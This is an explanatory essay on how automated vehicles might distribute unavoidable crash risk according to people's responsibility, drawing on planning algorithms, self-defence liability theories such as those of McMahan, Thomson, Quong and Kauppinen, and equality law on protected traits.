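# Can AI Systems Allocate Unavoidable Harm by Responsibility Without Using Proxies for Protected Traits?

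## What it means to allocate unavoidable harm

Unavoidable harm is harm, or a risk of harm, that no available action can prevent, although the choice of action affects who bears it. Moral philosophers have long discussed how to distribute it, mostly through cases of self-defence, rescue and scarce medical care. The problem arises in practice with automated vehicles, because their software continually chooses among paths that put different people at different levels of risk. One proposal is that the software should direct more of the risk toward people whose conduct created the danger. This proposal draws support from the philosophy of self-defence, but it could also lead to discrimination, because the software must infer responsibility from sensor data, which may vary with a person's age, disability or race.

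### How planning software compares paths

The motion planner is the part of a vehicle's software that chooses where to drive next. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes the distribution of risk explicit. The planner repeats four steps. First, it generates candidate paths and calculates, for each path, a separate risk for each road user it has detected. Second, it sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a set risk limit drops to a lower level, and the planner may use it only if no path in a higher level is available. Third, it gives each path in the best available level a penalty score. Fourth, it follows the path with the lowest score for one time step.

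Risk here means the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, a risk of one life. He also reproduces a table from a Google patent for a car that is stuck behind a truck and could change lanes to see the traffic light better. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so it adds a penalty of 1. Being hit from behind has a severity of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, so it adds 3. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a less severe event can carry more risk than a graver one if it is sufficiently more likely.

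In the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built, the probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, with a spread of uncertainty around the likeliest route. Severity runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm) and depends on the masses, speeds, angle and area of impact. The main quantity is the change in velocity that a collision forces on each party. For party A it is

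Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of collision. If a 1,500 kg car moving at 10 metres per second hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A curve fitted to US crash records converts the change into a severity, with different treatment for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. Probability times severity gives the risk at each moment, and the highest value along a path becomes that person's risk for the path.

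The planner still has to combine many people's risks into one cost. The simplest way is to average them. Geisslinger and colleagues add one term that penalises unequal risks and another that penalises the worst possible injury, however unlikely. They also discount the risk of road users who are responsible for the danger, which requires a method for scoring responsibility. They leave the public to decide how to weight these terms.

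### Risk in ordinary driving

Automated vehicles can allocate harm during ordinary driving, without a crash or even a near miss. Goodall describes a patent in which an automated vehicle travels between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Hitting the truck would be worse, so the vehicle keeps nearer to the car. The difference on any one trip is tiny, but over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody would have consented to this transfer of risk. A vehicle also distributes risk through how closely it follows other vehicles and how much room it leaves for pedestrians. Waiting carries risk too. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which draws on expert responses, notes that staying behind another vehicle may be safe at first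 and become less so as traffic changes.

Li and Okhrin (2025) argue in *Learning to Drive Ethically* that attention to rare dilemmas can obscure everyday driving choices, which cumulatively determine public safety. They trained a driving agent to limit the combined probability and severity of harm to all road users.

In simulations, changing a vehicle's planning objective was enough to move risk between people. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran 683 traffic scenarios and compared a vehicle that minimised only its own risk with one that balanced its own risk against everyone else's. The balancing vehicle accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These are changes in calculated risk, not injuries, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users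 were about the vehicle's next move.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose a vehicle cannot stop in time. Ana has stepped into the road against a red signal, and Ben is standing on the pavement. The vehicle can go straight or swerve. The invented figures below give each person's expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the injury would be equally severe for both.

| Path | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
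| Go straight | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Swerve | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The harm-minimising rule is to choose the action with the lowest total expected harm, whoever bears it. It directs the vehicle at Ben.

The rule has several strengths. It counts a given risk to Ana exactly as much as the same risk to Ben. Someone with an even chance of being Ana or Ben would face an expected harm of 0.16 if the vehicle went straight and 0.11 if it swerved, and so would have reason to prefer the rule before learning which person they were. Goodall adds that investigators can trace such risk calculations after a crash, and that the calculations always yield some action, whereas fixed prohibitions can conflict and leave a vehicle to halt on a fast road. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Kauppinen rejects the rule as a general guide but still thinks that a driver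 who must run over either one innocent person or three should steer toward the one.

Minimising total harm goes wrong when many small harms add up to outweigh a serious one. Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or run an equal risk of starting a rockslide that will crush a thousand parked cars. With enough cars, minimising the total would mean endangering the cyclist, which he thinks cannot be right. He therefore proposes Minimize Relevant Harms, the principle that, other things being equal, we should minimise the sum of expected harms but count a harm only if it grounds a claim that is strong enough compared with competing claims.

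The idea comes from Voorhoeve (2014), who holds in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* that saving enough people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one life, but saving any number from a very minor harm cannot. His later paper, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives a test for which claims count against a stronger one. Imagine a person who gives his own interests as much weight as morality allows. His claim counts if he could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. He may save himself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but he may not do the same to avoid a headache. In a survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, about 64% gave answers that fit this view, and 31% would not let any number of cases of either ailment outweigh a death. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy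 mailing list, so the figures are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

Limits of this kind do not help Ben. Swerving lowers Ana's risk by 0.28 and raises Ben's by 0.18. There is one person on each side and the injuries are equally grave, so there are no trivial harms to exclude. If all else is equal between the two, Minimize Relevant Harms also directs the vehicle toward Ben.

The choice resembles the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Real crashes differ in important ways. The trolley problem has two options with certain outcomes, while a vehicle usually has a range of manoeuvres, uncertain sensor readings and only probabilities of injury. Programmers also decide in advance for every vehicle that will run their software, whereas the bystander makes a single decision on the spot. Kauppinen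 cites the point that regulating such vehicles is a political choice as well as a matter of individual morality. He considers the most important difference to be that everyone on the tracks is stipulated to be innocent, while people in traffic sometimes are not.

Ana created the danger by stepping out against the signal, while Ben was standing where pedestrians are supposed to stand. If the vehicle swerves, he is harmed because of her choice. McMahan gives a case with the same structure in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. The victim of a murderous attack can stop the attacker either by breaking his arm or by a method that leaves him unharmed but breaks a bystander's finger. The broken finger is the smaller harm, yet McMahan thinks the victim should break the attacker's arm, because the attacker has made himself liable to that injury and the bystander has not.

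Whether Ana is liable affects what could justify swerving at Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) entry separates two justifications for harming someone. A lesser-evil justification overrides a right that the person still holds. The harm averted must be substantially greater than the harm done, and on a widespread view the injured person has a claim to compensation. A liability justification applies when the person has no right against the harm in the circumstances. If Ana and Ben both keep their rights, the vehicle will infringe someone's rights whichever way it goes, and choosing the smaller expected harm seems reasonable. If Ana is liable, going straight infringes no right of hers, and swerving at Ben needs a lesser-evil justification. Swerving would avert an expected harm of 0.28 and impose one of 0.18, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, which looks small compared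 with the five lives saved for one in the trolley case.

Liability does not settle every case, though. McMahan also describes a victim who can either kill a culpable attacker or stop him in a way that gives a bystander a painful bruise. He thinks she should bruise the bystander. Similarly, if swerving would at worst bruise Ben, few people would insist that the vehicle go straight at Ana.

### Liability, desert, blame and the law

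A person is liable to harm, in this sense, if they have lost by their own action the right not to be harmed in a particular way. Theories of liability differ on whether crossing against a red signal is enough.

On the common understanding, desert does not depend on whether the harm would do any good. A murderer can deserve to suffer even if his suffering will protect nobody. McMahan, by contrast, treats liability as a matter of "justice in the distribution of harm when some harm is unavoidable". So if the vehicle could brake in time, Ana would not be liable to any harm, however careless she had been.

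Blame requires fault, but on some accounts liability does not. In McMahan's best-known example, which remains contested, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control through freak bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. Nobody blames the driver, but McMahan holds that he is liable to defensive harm because he chose to do something he knew carried a risk to others.

Legal liability usually means owing compensation or facing a penalty. For example, an employer may have to pay for a crash that an employee caused while making deliveries, but the employer still has a right not to be physically harmed.

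### Protected traits and the two demands

A protected trait is a characteristic for which law or ethics restricts treating people differently. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Other legal systems have different lists.

Under the Act, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A planner that gave less weight to the injuries of one racial group would discriminate directly. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, when whoever applies it cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry gives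 the example of an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma in a place where fewer Black people than white people have finished high school. The rule puts Black applicants at a disadvantage even if the employer never thinks about race.

Protected traits can enter the calculation even before responsibility is considered. Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, and a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man. A harm-minimising planner that used those figures would tend to steer toward the young rather than the old, and toward men rather than women. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age and gender out of their harm model, accepting somewhat less accurate injury predictions to keep personal characteristics out of the choice.

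The software should therefore meet two requirements. First, when harm is unavoidable, who bears it should depend partly on responsibility, so it should matter that Ana created the danger and Ben did not. Second, protected traits should not affect the decision, whether the software uses them directly or through a proxy, a feature that stands in for such a trait. These requirements are compatible in principle. But suppose a man with a walking frame starts crossing on green and is still in the road when the signal turns red. A system that records only his position and the colour of the light will record the same thing for him as it did for Ana.

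## When a person becomes liable to defensive harm

Whether Ana made herself liable by crossing on red depends on what it takes to lose a right against harm. Philosophers have mostly studied this through self-defence, where one person will kill another unless someone stops him. They disagree about how much the threatening person must have done, known or intended. Four cases show where they disagree:

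- The culpable attacker: a man who has long hated you drives a truck at you across a meadow, and you can stop him only by blowing up the truck.
- The falling man: a villain pushes a man off a cliff. He will land on you, killing you but surviving himself, unless you kill him first.
- The rigged switch: a terrorist has secretly wired a stranger's bathroom light switch to a bomb next to you, and the stranger is about to turn on the light.
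- Conscientious Driver: McMahan's careful driver, whose car has gone out of control, will kill a pedestrian unless she blows up the car with him in it.

### A threat to someone's rights

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) argues that everyone has, other things being equal, a right not to be killed by anyone else. The man in the truck loses his right against you because he will violate yours unless you kill him, so you may kill him. A bystander is not about to violate anyone's right and therefore keeps his own. You may not turn a runaway trolley onto him, or knock him off a narrow bridge into the valley as you escape across it.

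The man's hatred plays no part in this argument. Suppose that a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He is not at fault and would have an excellent excuse for killing you, but he still has no right to do so. Thomson concludes that he too would violate your right. She says the same of the falling man, who does nothing at all. In reply to the objection that merely falling on you is not killing you, she argues that we can correctly say that a piano killed someone it fell on. By the same reasoning, the stranger at the rigged switch and the conscientious driver are liable too.

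McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, objects that rights constrain how people may act, and that they can no more constrain a man in free fall than they can a boulder or a charging tiger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a partial answer for Thomson's defenders. They can say that only moral agents have duties, which excludes boulders, and that an agent can fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch he promised to attend.

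Frowe, another philosopher of defensive killing, raises a different problem. Someone who maliciously blocks your escape from a fire seems liable to defensive harm. If a person can violate a right without fault or agency, someone who blocks your way innocently should be liable too. Yet Thomson says you may not knock an innocent man off a bridge to escape.

### Responsibility for the threat

Otsuka and McMahan argued separately in 1994 that you may not kill the falling man. He is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is, so if killing a bystander to save yourself is wrong, killing him is wrong too. McMahan (2018) restated the argument, saying that neither the falling man nor the bystander has forfeited the right to life, and that killing either would not normally be the lesser evil.

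Both philosophers hold the responsibility account, on which a person is liable if she is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, even if she is not at fault. For Otsuka, a person is responsible if she is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows that they are dangerous. In *If One Can't Lose Such a Right in These Circumstances*, Otsuka (2022) compares her to an investor who loses money on the stock market. Both took an avoidable risk, and it is not unfair that they bear the loss.

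McMahan's version has several conditions, and each rules someone out.

1. The threatened harm must be unjust, meaning that the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. A murderer cannot plead self-defence when his victim shoots back.
2. The person must be a morally responsible agent who acts voluntarily. The falling man does not act, so he is not liable.
3. The danger must be foreseeable. Either the action is of a type known to carry a risk of significant harm to others, as driving is, or the person should have foreseen a non-negligible risk in the circumstances. The stranger at the rigged switch fails this condition, as does the man in McMahan's own example, whose phone a villain has turned into a detonator.
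4. The action must cause the threat in the right way. A murderer's mother could have foreseen a tiny chance that her child would kill someone, but she is not responsible for what he does. An official who invented legal excuses for torture is liable, even though someone else carries it out. McMahan does not say exactly which causal connections count.
5. The action must lack objective justification, which depends on all the facts, including those that nobody knew. A pilot in a just war who bombs a military target, foreseeing a proportionate number of civilian deaths, has such a justification. The conscientious driver does not, because nothing justifies driving a car that is in fact about to run someone down.
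6. The risk must turn into an actual threat. If two careful drivers take the same risk and only one loses control, only that one is liable.

Frowe adds a condition, which Kauppinen adopts, that a person is responsible for a threat only if she had a reasonable alternative. This means another action that would not have placed an unreasonable burden on her or on others. The condition can change who is liable in realistic cases. McMahan holds that an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident is liable, just as the conscientious driver is. Kauppinen thinks a driver is probably not liable at all if she is a heart attack patient's only way of reaching hospital in time.

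### Culpability

In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Bolinger (2020) groups Ferzan, Rodin and Alexander as defenders of more culpability-driven accounts of liability. On a strict version, a person is liable only if they are blameworthy for the threat.

*Culpable Aggression* (Ferzan, 2012) states conditions for liability in terms close to those of criminal law. Defensive force does not wrong an aggressor who intends to kill purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, who has no justification or excuse, and whom the defender must kill to survive. Nor does it wrong someone who knows that his behaviour may lead the defender to believe he is such an aggressor, and who has no justification or excuse for that behaviour. A prankster who points a realistic fake gun at a stranger could therefore be liable. Ferzan does not include negligence, in which a person fails to notice a danger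 that he should have noticed.

Of the four people in the test cases, only the man in the truck is culpable. In *Self-Defense and Culpability*, McMahan (2005) says that Ferzan is in a minority in rejecting self-defence against innocent threateners. He lists Rodin among those who have argued that self-defence is normally wrong against at least some innocent threateners. Many people find this view too restrictive, because it seems to leave the pedestrian with no right to stop the car.

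Culpability also raises the question of whether a blameworthy person can be liable without posing any threat. McMahan imagines a villain who keeps pulling the trigger of a gun that you have secretly emptied, while a second gunman, whom you cannot hit, takes aim at you from a basement window. If you shoot the first man, his body will block the window, and McMahan thinks you may do so. But he cannot find a principled way to distinguish this case from ones in which the man merely intends to kill you, tried to kill somebody else a year ago, or is just a thoroughly nasty person. In the last case, the man would be liable because of his character rather than anything he is doing. This is one reason to require that a liable person has caused a threat, and McMahan keeps that requirement.

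### Quong's moral status account

Quong agrees that liability requires responsibility but not blame. He adds that a person becomes liable only by treating someone else as lacking a right that the other person has. In his "moral status" account, status means the standing every person has as a holder of rights, not membership in a group such as a race or an age group.

The condition is easiest to see in a case of mistaken defence. A man's car breaks down at night and he knocks at a house to ask for help. He does not know that his identical twin, a murderer, has just escaped from prison. The resident reasonably takes him for the murderer and attacks him with a knife. Her evidence supports the attack only if she assumes that the man has lost his right not to be attacked. He has not lost it, so Quong holds that she is liable. The conscientious driver makes no such assumption. Driving carefully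 is reasonable even if every pedestrian has full rights, because the risk is tiny and the practice benefits people generally. Quong therefore holds that the driver is not liable.

Otsuka doubts that the driver's case differs from the resident's. Quong defends the driver by arguing that nobody can reasonably demand that people give up careful driving. But nobody can reasonably demand that the resident let an apparent murderer kill her, either. By that standard, the twin never had a right against her attack, so she did not treat him as lacking a right he had. Quong answers that what we can reasonably demand settles which rights people start with, while losing a right depends on what its holder has actually done. This gives people control over whether they keep their rights. Otsuka replies that people care about control over their lives, and that having fewer rights to begin with reduces that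 control too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark objects that the account is too narrow, because a mistake about whether an action endangers anyone at all can also seem to make a person liable. In *Mortal Mistakes*, Christie argues that culpability is relevant to liability, which Quong denies.

### Where the verdicts part

| Account | Culpable attacker | Falling man | Rigged switch | Conscientious Driver |
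|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson: threatened rights | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Otsuka and McMahan: responsibility | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Ferzan: culpability | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Quong: moral status | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Everyone agrees about the man in the truck. Ferzan and Quong reach the same verdicts on all four cases, but they disagree about the blameless resident with the knife, whom Quong considers liable.

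A victim may sometimes be permitted to use force against someone who is not liable. Quong thinks each of us may give extra weight to our own life, so the pedestrian may blow up the car even though the driver has kept his rights. On his view, the driver has the same permission, so he may fight back. Thomson rejects such permissions. She argues that if I had a special licence because my own life was at stake, it is hard to see why it would cover only people who threaten me, and why a starving prisoner could not eat a baby.

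This dispute matters for anyone who must choose between two strangers. A permission to favour oneself or one's family does not obviously extend to an outsider, whereas Thomson holds that an outsider may generally kill in your defence whenever you may kill in your own. A vehicle that must endanger one of two people in the road is in the outsider's position, so its choice would have to be justified by liability or as the lesser evil.

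### Necessity, proportionality and degrees of liability

Even a liable person keeps some protection. Necessity requires the defender to avert the threat by the least harmful means, after discounting harm to anyone liable to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who can either push his attacker off a ledge, breaking the attacker's leg, or jump and break his own arm. Whether he may push depends on the size of the discount. Suppose, using invented figures, that the broken leg counts as 10 units of harm and the broken arm as 6. If harm to the attacker counts for half, pushing him counts as only 5 units, so the victim may push. If it counts for nine tenths, pushing him counts as 9, so the victim should jump.

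Whether killing an attacker is necessary also depends on how likely each defensive option is to succeed. If killing him would work nine times in ten and breaking his arm only one time in ten, killing him still seems necessary. If breaking his arm would work seven times in ten, killing him may not be necessary.

McMahan treats necessity as part of liability, so a gunman, however wicked, is not liable to lethal force if his victim could escape safely by parachute. Frowe thinks the gunman is liable to any proportionate harm that would avert the threat, even if a less harmful means is available. She still considers needless force wrong, but not because it violates his rights.

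Proportionality compares the harm done with the harm averted. A woman who faces a slap may not stop it with a flamethrower, even if she has no other defence. McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits harm to people who are liable, from wide proportionality, which limits harm to people who are not. Someone who throws a grenade at an attacker standing next to a passer-by has to satisfy both limits. The limit on harm to the passer-by is far stricter, because harming him can be justified only as the lesser evil.

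Liability also comes in degrees, according to McMahan. It grows with a person's responsibility and fault, and the more liable he is, the more others may do to him without wronging him. The conscientious driver is liable only to a low degree. Kauppinen illustrates this with a pedestrian who could save herself either by killing the driver or by diverting his car into a tree. She should divert the car, even though she would lose a finger and he would lose a leg.

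Quong doubts that an attacker's fault affects how much force the victim may use. He imagines two muggers who threaten the same violence, one of them under mild pressure from other people. It seems odd that the pressured mugger's victim should have to hold back more than the other victim. On Quong's view, the limit on force depends on how important the threatened right is.

### Is careful driving enough?

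McMahan's verdict on the conscientious driver has drawn the most criticism. Lazar argues that choosing a slightly risky activity, and then having bizarre bad luck, is too slight a basis for losing the right to life. He also questions whether the driver and the pedestrian differ much, since the pedestrian chose to walk beside a road knowing that cars occasionally go out of control. Both therefore helped create a situation in which one must die. On this view, tossing a coin might be fairer than making the driver bear all the harm.

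The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a related objection to McMahan's distinction between the driver and the stranger at the switch. Someone could have wired a light switch to a bomb, though this is much less likely than a driver losing control of a car. McMahan's account therefore makes who may be killed depend on a small difference between two very small probabilities. He answers that driving is a type of activity known to be risky, and switching on a light is not. But this depends on how we describe the type, since careful driving in a well-maintained car is much safer than driving in general.

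The account could also make a great many people liable. McMahan himself raises the objection that anyone who goes out in public may be carrying a flu virus without symptoms and may pass it to someone it will kill. The problem is more serious when many people pose the threat, because narrow proportionality usually compares one threatening person with one victim. If each of twenty people is liable to lethal force, the victim may apparently kill all twenty to save herself. Many people accept this when the twenty are murderers, but it is much harder to accept when they are barely responsible for the danger.

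McMahan replies, in part, that taking a risk does not make anyone liable until the risk becomes a threat. Nearly all car journeys end safely, so few drivers ever become liable. This reduces the number of liable people, but it does not show that the unlucky few have done enough to be liable to be killed.

If liability comes in degrees and the driver is only slightly liable, others may harm him only a little on that basis, and the pedestrian must accept some injury if this would spare the driver's life. It is then hard to explain how slight liability could ever justify killing him. Bazargan and others propose that liability justifies part of the harm and that the rest is justified as the lesser evil. *On Bazargan's "Hybrid Account" of the Permissibility of Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* objects that the lesser-evil part provides the whole justification, which would leave the driver's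 liability with no role.

McMahan relies mainly on fairness. He concedes that the pedestrian could have stayed at home and that the moral difference between her and the driver is comparatively slight. But the driver exposed her to a risk of serious harm, and she imposed no comparable risk on him. If one of them must bear all the harm, even a slight difference is a reason why he should bear it. In later work he extends this to several people who share responsibility, arguing that the most responsible person should bear all the harm when they cannot divide it.

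This seems a good reason for choosing between two people who face equal harms when nothing else separates them. It is a weaker reason for imposing a large harm on the driver to spare the pedestrian a small one, and McMahan does not use it that way. His argument also assumes that the harm cannot be divided. That is true of a death, but a risk of death can often be shared, and in those cases McMahan thinks the pedestrian may have to bear part of it. He adds that most people's intuitions about this case are weak or doubtful, so their agreement with his verdict would do little to confirm his theory.

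### What a third party would have to know

On Thomson's account, an outsider needs to know who will kill whom, whether force would prevent it, and whether the potential victim still has a right not to be killed. Whether the victim still has that right can depend on what happened earlier, since an attacker and a defender may look alike when the outsider arrives. But the outsider does not need to know what anyone intended or understood.

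Under the responsibility account, an outsider needs more information to judge whether a person is liable. He must know whether she acted voluntarily, could control her actions, and could have foreseen the danger. On Frowe's version, he must also know what else she could have done and what burden each alternative would have placed on her. McMahan admits that people defending themselves usually have little or no reliable information about why the other person acted, and he gives this as one reason not to make a driver's liability depend on the purpose of the trip.

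Culpability is even harder to establish. Bolinger points out that, insofar as culpability depends on intentions and other mental states, nobody can confirm it from observable behaviour alone. On Quong's account, an outsider must work out what evidence the person had and whether her action was reasonable only on the assumption that someone had lost a right.

None of these accounts makes liability depend on conduct alone. Thomson's depends least on a person's mental state, but it does not require conduct, since it holds the falling man liable for where his body is going. The others require both conduct and certain facts about capacity, knowledge, alternatives or intention. For example, if two people step off a kerb in exactly the same way, one knowing that a car is coming and the other acting on a delusion, Otsuka's conditions allow only the one who understands the danger to be responsible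 for it.

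## From self-defence to accidents

Theories of defensive harm concern people who pose threats. Ana does not threaten Ben. She is standing in the vehicle's path, and he will be in danger only if the vehicle swerves. So even if the responsibility account is right about self-defence, it does not follow that Ana lost any right by crossing on red. Kauppinen tries to close this gap. He draws inspiration from McMahan's account, without assuming it is true, and argues that people can become liable to harm in an accident by creating a situation in which someone has to bear a risk.

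### Three crashes

Kauppinen starts with a case called Reckless. Three students, Tom, Dick and Harry, race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. Ricky realises what is going on but cannot brake in time. There is a wall on her left, and on the footpath to her right Sven is walking back to work. She must risk either three lives or one. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer at Sven, even though fewer people would be in danger, because the students forced the choice on her and Sven did nothing to bring it about.

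He supports this verdict by asking what Sven and the students could each do in self-defence. If Ricky steered at Sven, and Sven had a shield that could deflect the truck toward the students, it seems Sven could permissibly use it. But it does not seem that the students could permissibly deflect the truck toward Sven.

In Lost Runners, the movements are almost the same as in the students' case, but what the people in the road could have known is different. Three runners in the Stockholm marathon believe, with very good reason, that their route is closed to traffic. Misleading signs send them the wrong way, and they jump over a barrier in front of Billy's car. Billy can avoid them only by steering toward Ned, a pedestrian. The runners caused the danger just as much as the students did, but they had no way of realising it, so Kauppinen holds that they have kept their rights. Billy will infringe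 somebody's rights whatever he does, so he should steer toward Ned and endanger one person instead of three.

In Pushers, two people shove an innocent man into the path of a car because they think he has insulted them. Kauppinen thinks the driver should direct the risk at the two pushers if she can, although hitting the man in the road would harm fewer people.

### The two principles

From these verdicts Kauppinen builds an account of when someone is at least minimally responsible for a risky situation. There are three conditions:

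- Foreseeable risk: she was in a position to know that her action would create a non-negligible risk of such a situation. Whether a risk is negligible depends on its severity as well as its probability, so even a minute risk of a nuclear meltdown counts.
- A reasonable alternative: this is the condition that Kauppinen takes from Frowe.
- Voluntary action: she acted voluntarily. Kauppinen does not try to say exactly what this involves.

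The marathon runners are not responsible, because they could not have foreseen the risk. The students would not be responsible either if they had been running from a terrorist attack, because they would have had no reasonable alternative.

Under the Responsibility Account of Liability to Accidental Harm, when an accident is inevitable, a person is liable to harm if and only if she is at least minimally responsible for creating a situation in which someone must suffer harm or a risk of it, and the risk can be shifted to her. A separate principle, Required Risk-Shifting, covers what a driver should do. Anyone who can shift risk from people who are not liable to people who are is presumptively required to do so, ideally in a way that reflects how liable they are, and is required not to shift it in the opposite direction. The presumption allows exceptions. For example, a parent may have no duty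 to steer toward her own child, even if the child is liable. Where Required Risk-Shifting applies, it takes precedence over minimising harm.

Ana meets all three conditions, assuming she saw and understood the signal. She knew that stepping out might force a driver to choose, she could have waited, and nobody made her go. Ben meets none of them. The vehicle is already heading for Ana, so swerving would move the risk from someone who is liable to someone who is not. On Kauppinen's principles, the vehicle should go straight, even though swerving would lower the total expected harm from 0.32 to 0.22.

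Small changes to the story reverse the answer. If Ana was running from an attacker, or if a faulty pedestrian signal was showing green, she is not liable, and the vehicle should swerve because swerving would cause less total harm. The same is true of the man with the walking frame who set out on green. He may well have known that he would not reach the far side in time, but his only alternative was to stop crossing roads, which is too much to ask.

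### Protecting Ben without mentioning responsibility

There are other ways to explain why the vehicle should not swerve at Ben. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, distinguish people "involved" in a crash from those "uninvolved", and argue that a vehicle should not draw the uninvolved in, even to reduce the number of deaths. They give two versions of the distinction without choosing between them.

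The rights version comes from Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem. An uninvolved person, meaning one who would be unharmed if the vehicle took no action, has a right not to be injured, and this outranks other people's right to be saved. The claims version comes from Thomson. She imagines five railway workers who know that their stretch of track is dangerous and are paid more for it, and a picnicker whom the mayor has invited to eat on a side track that he guaranteed was safe. If the mayor has to decide where the trolley goes, the picnicker has the stronger claim on him, and the five should die. Similarly, a pedestrian on a pavement can reasonably expect to be safe there and has not chosen to accept the hazards of the road.

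Both versions protect Ben, and neither requires Ana to have done anything wrong. The table shows how much difference this makes by comparing who should bear the risk under the rights version and under Kauppinen's principles, assuming that everyone would suffer equally serious harm.

| Case | Harm-minimising rule | Kauppinen | Hübner and White, rights version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Sven | The three students | The three students |
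| Lost Runners | Ned | Ned | The three runners |
| Pushers | The man in the road | The two pushers | The man in the road |
| Ana and Ben | Ben | Ana | Ana |

The rights version seems wrong about Pushers, since it makes the victim of an assault bear the risk instead of his attackers. The claims version could avoid this, because Hübner and White allow carelessness and similar factors to weaken a claim, but it then comes much closer to Kauppinen's view. The rights version has another problem if a self-driving vehicle is more like the driver of a runaway trolley than like a bystander. Foot thought that the driver has a duty not to kill any of the people he might hit, so he should kill as few as possible. In that case, nobody's right outranks anyone else's.

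The rights version is easier to build into a vehicle because it only requires predicting who will be hit if the vehicle stays on course. But it treats the man with the walking frame the same as Ana. He will be hit if the vehicle does nothing, so he counts as involved, however blameless he is.

### Luck and the value of choice

Kauppinen's main argument for making responsibility count is about fairness. He relies on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which is how a person's chosen gambles turn out, and brute luck, which is all other luck. Being hit by the truck would be bad option luck for the students but bad brute luck for Sven. Luck egalitarianism holds, very roughly, that benefits and harms should reflect people's choices but not their unchosen circumstances. On that view, it is unfair for Sven to be harmed because the students chose to race.

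Kauppinen argues that Sven did not gamble too just because vehicles occasionally leave the road. Every action carries some risk, as does living in a house that a meteor might hit, and if every small risk counted as a gamble, there would be no brute luck. He admits that the distinction between gambles and brute luck is not always clear.

He also sketches an argument from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is permissible roughly when it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. For Scanlon, a person's objection to a risky policy is weaker if the policy lets her choose to avoid the risk. Suppose officials have to move hazardous material to a safe place, and someone is harmed in the process. She may have no complaint if they gave her ample warning and a real chance to keep away. Ana's objection to a rule that leaves the risk on her is weak for the same reason,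 because she could have avoided it by waiting for the signal, whereas Ben was already doing what pedestrians are supposed to do.

This competes with an argument for the harm-minimising rule, that anyone who did not know whether she would be Ana or Ben would want the lower total harm. Hübner and White find a version of that argument in work by Gogoll and Müller, and object that it would equally support John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors who need organs for two or more dying patients kill a randomly selected healthy person and distribute his organs. Everyone would have a better chance of survival under the lottery, but hardly anyone would accept it. The objection shows that a person could reasonably care about more than her chances of survival when choosing a rule, but it does not show that responsibility is the missing consideration.

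Scanlon's idea is more cautious than luck egalitarianism, because it depends on the quality of the choice that people had. A warning that someone could not hear, or an opportunity that she could not use, does little to weaken her objection. Kauppinen also mentions a rule-consequentialist argument that people would have less incentive to avoid creating danger if everyone ignored responsibility in distributing harm. This argument adds little in Ana's case. People already have an excellent reason not to step in front of a moving car, and few are likely to cross more carefully because of what the vehicle might do in the last half second.

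### Ana threatens nobody

Kauppinen concedes that the students in Reckless pose no significant risk to anyone, so liability to defensive harm is not at issue. But without them, Ricky would have had no risk to distribute. Kauppinen thinks this is enough for McMahan's responsibility account to apply, because the luck egalitarian ideas behind it were never limited to self-defence and, if anything, fit the distribution of inevitable harm more easily. He quotes Kerah Gordon-Solmon, another defender of the account, who sees something unfair in "offloading" the harm from one person's risky activity onto an innocent third party.

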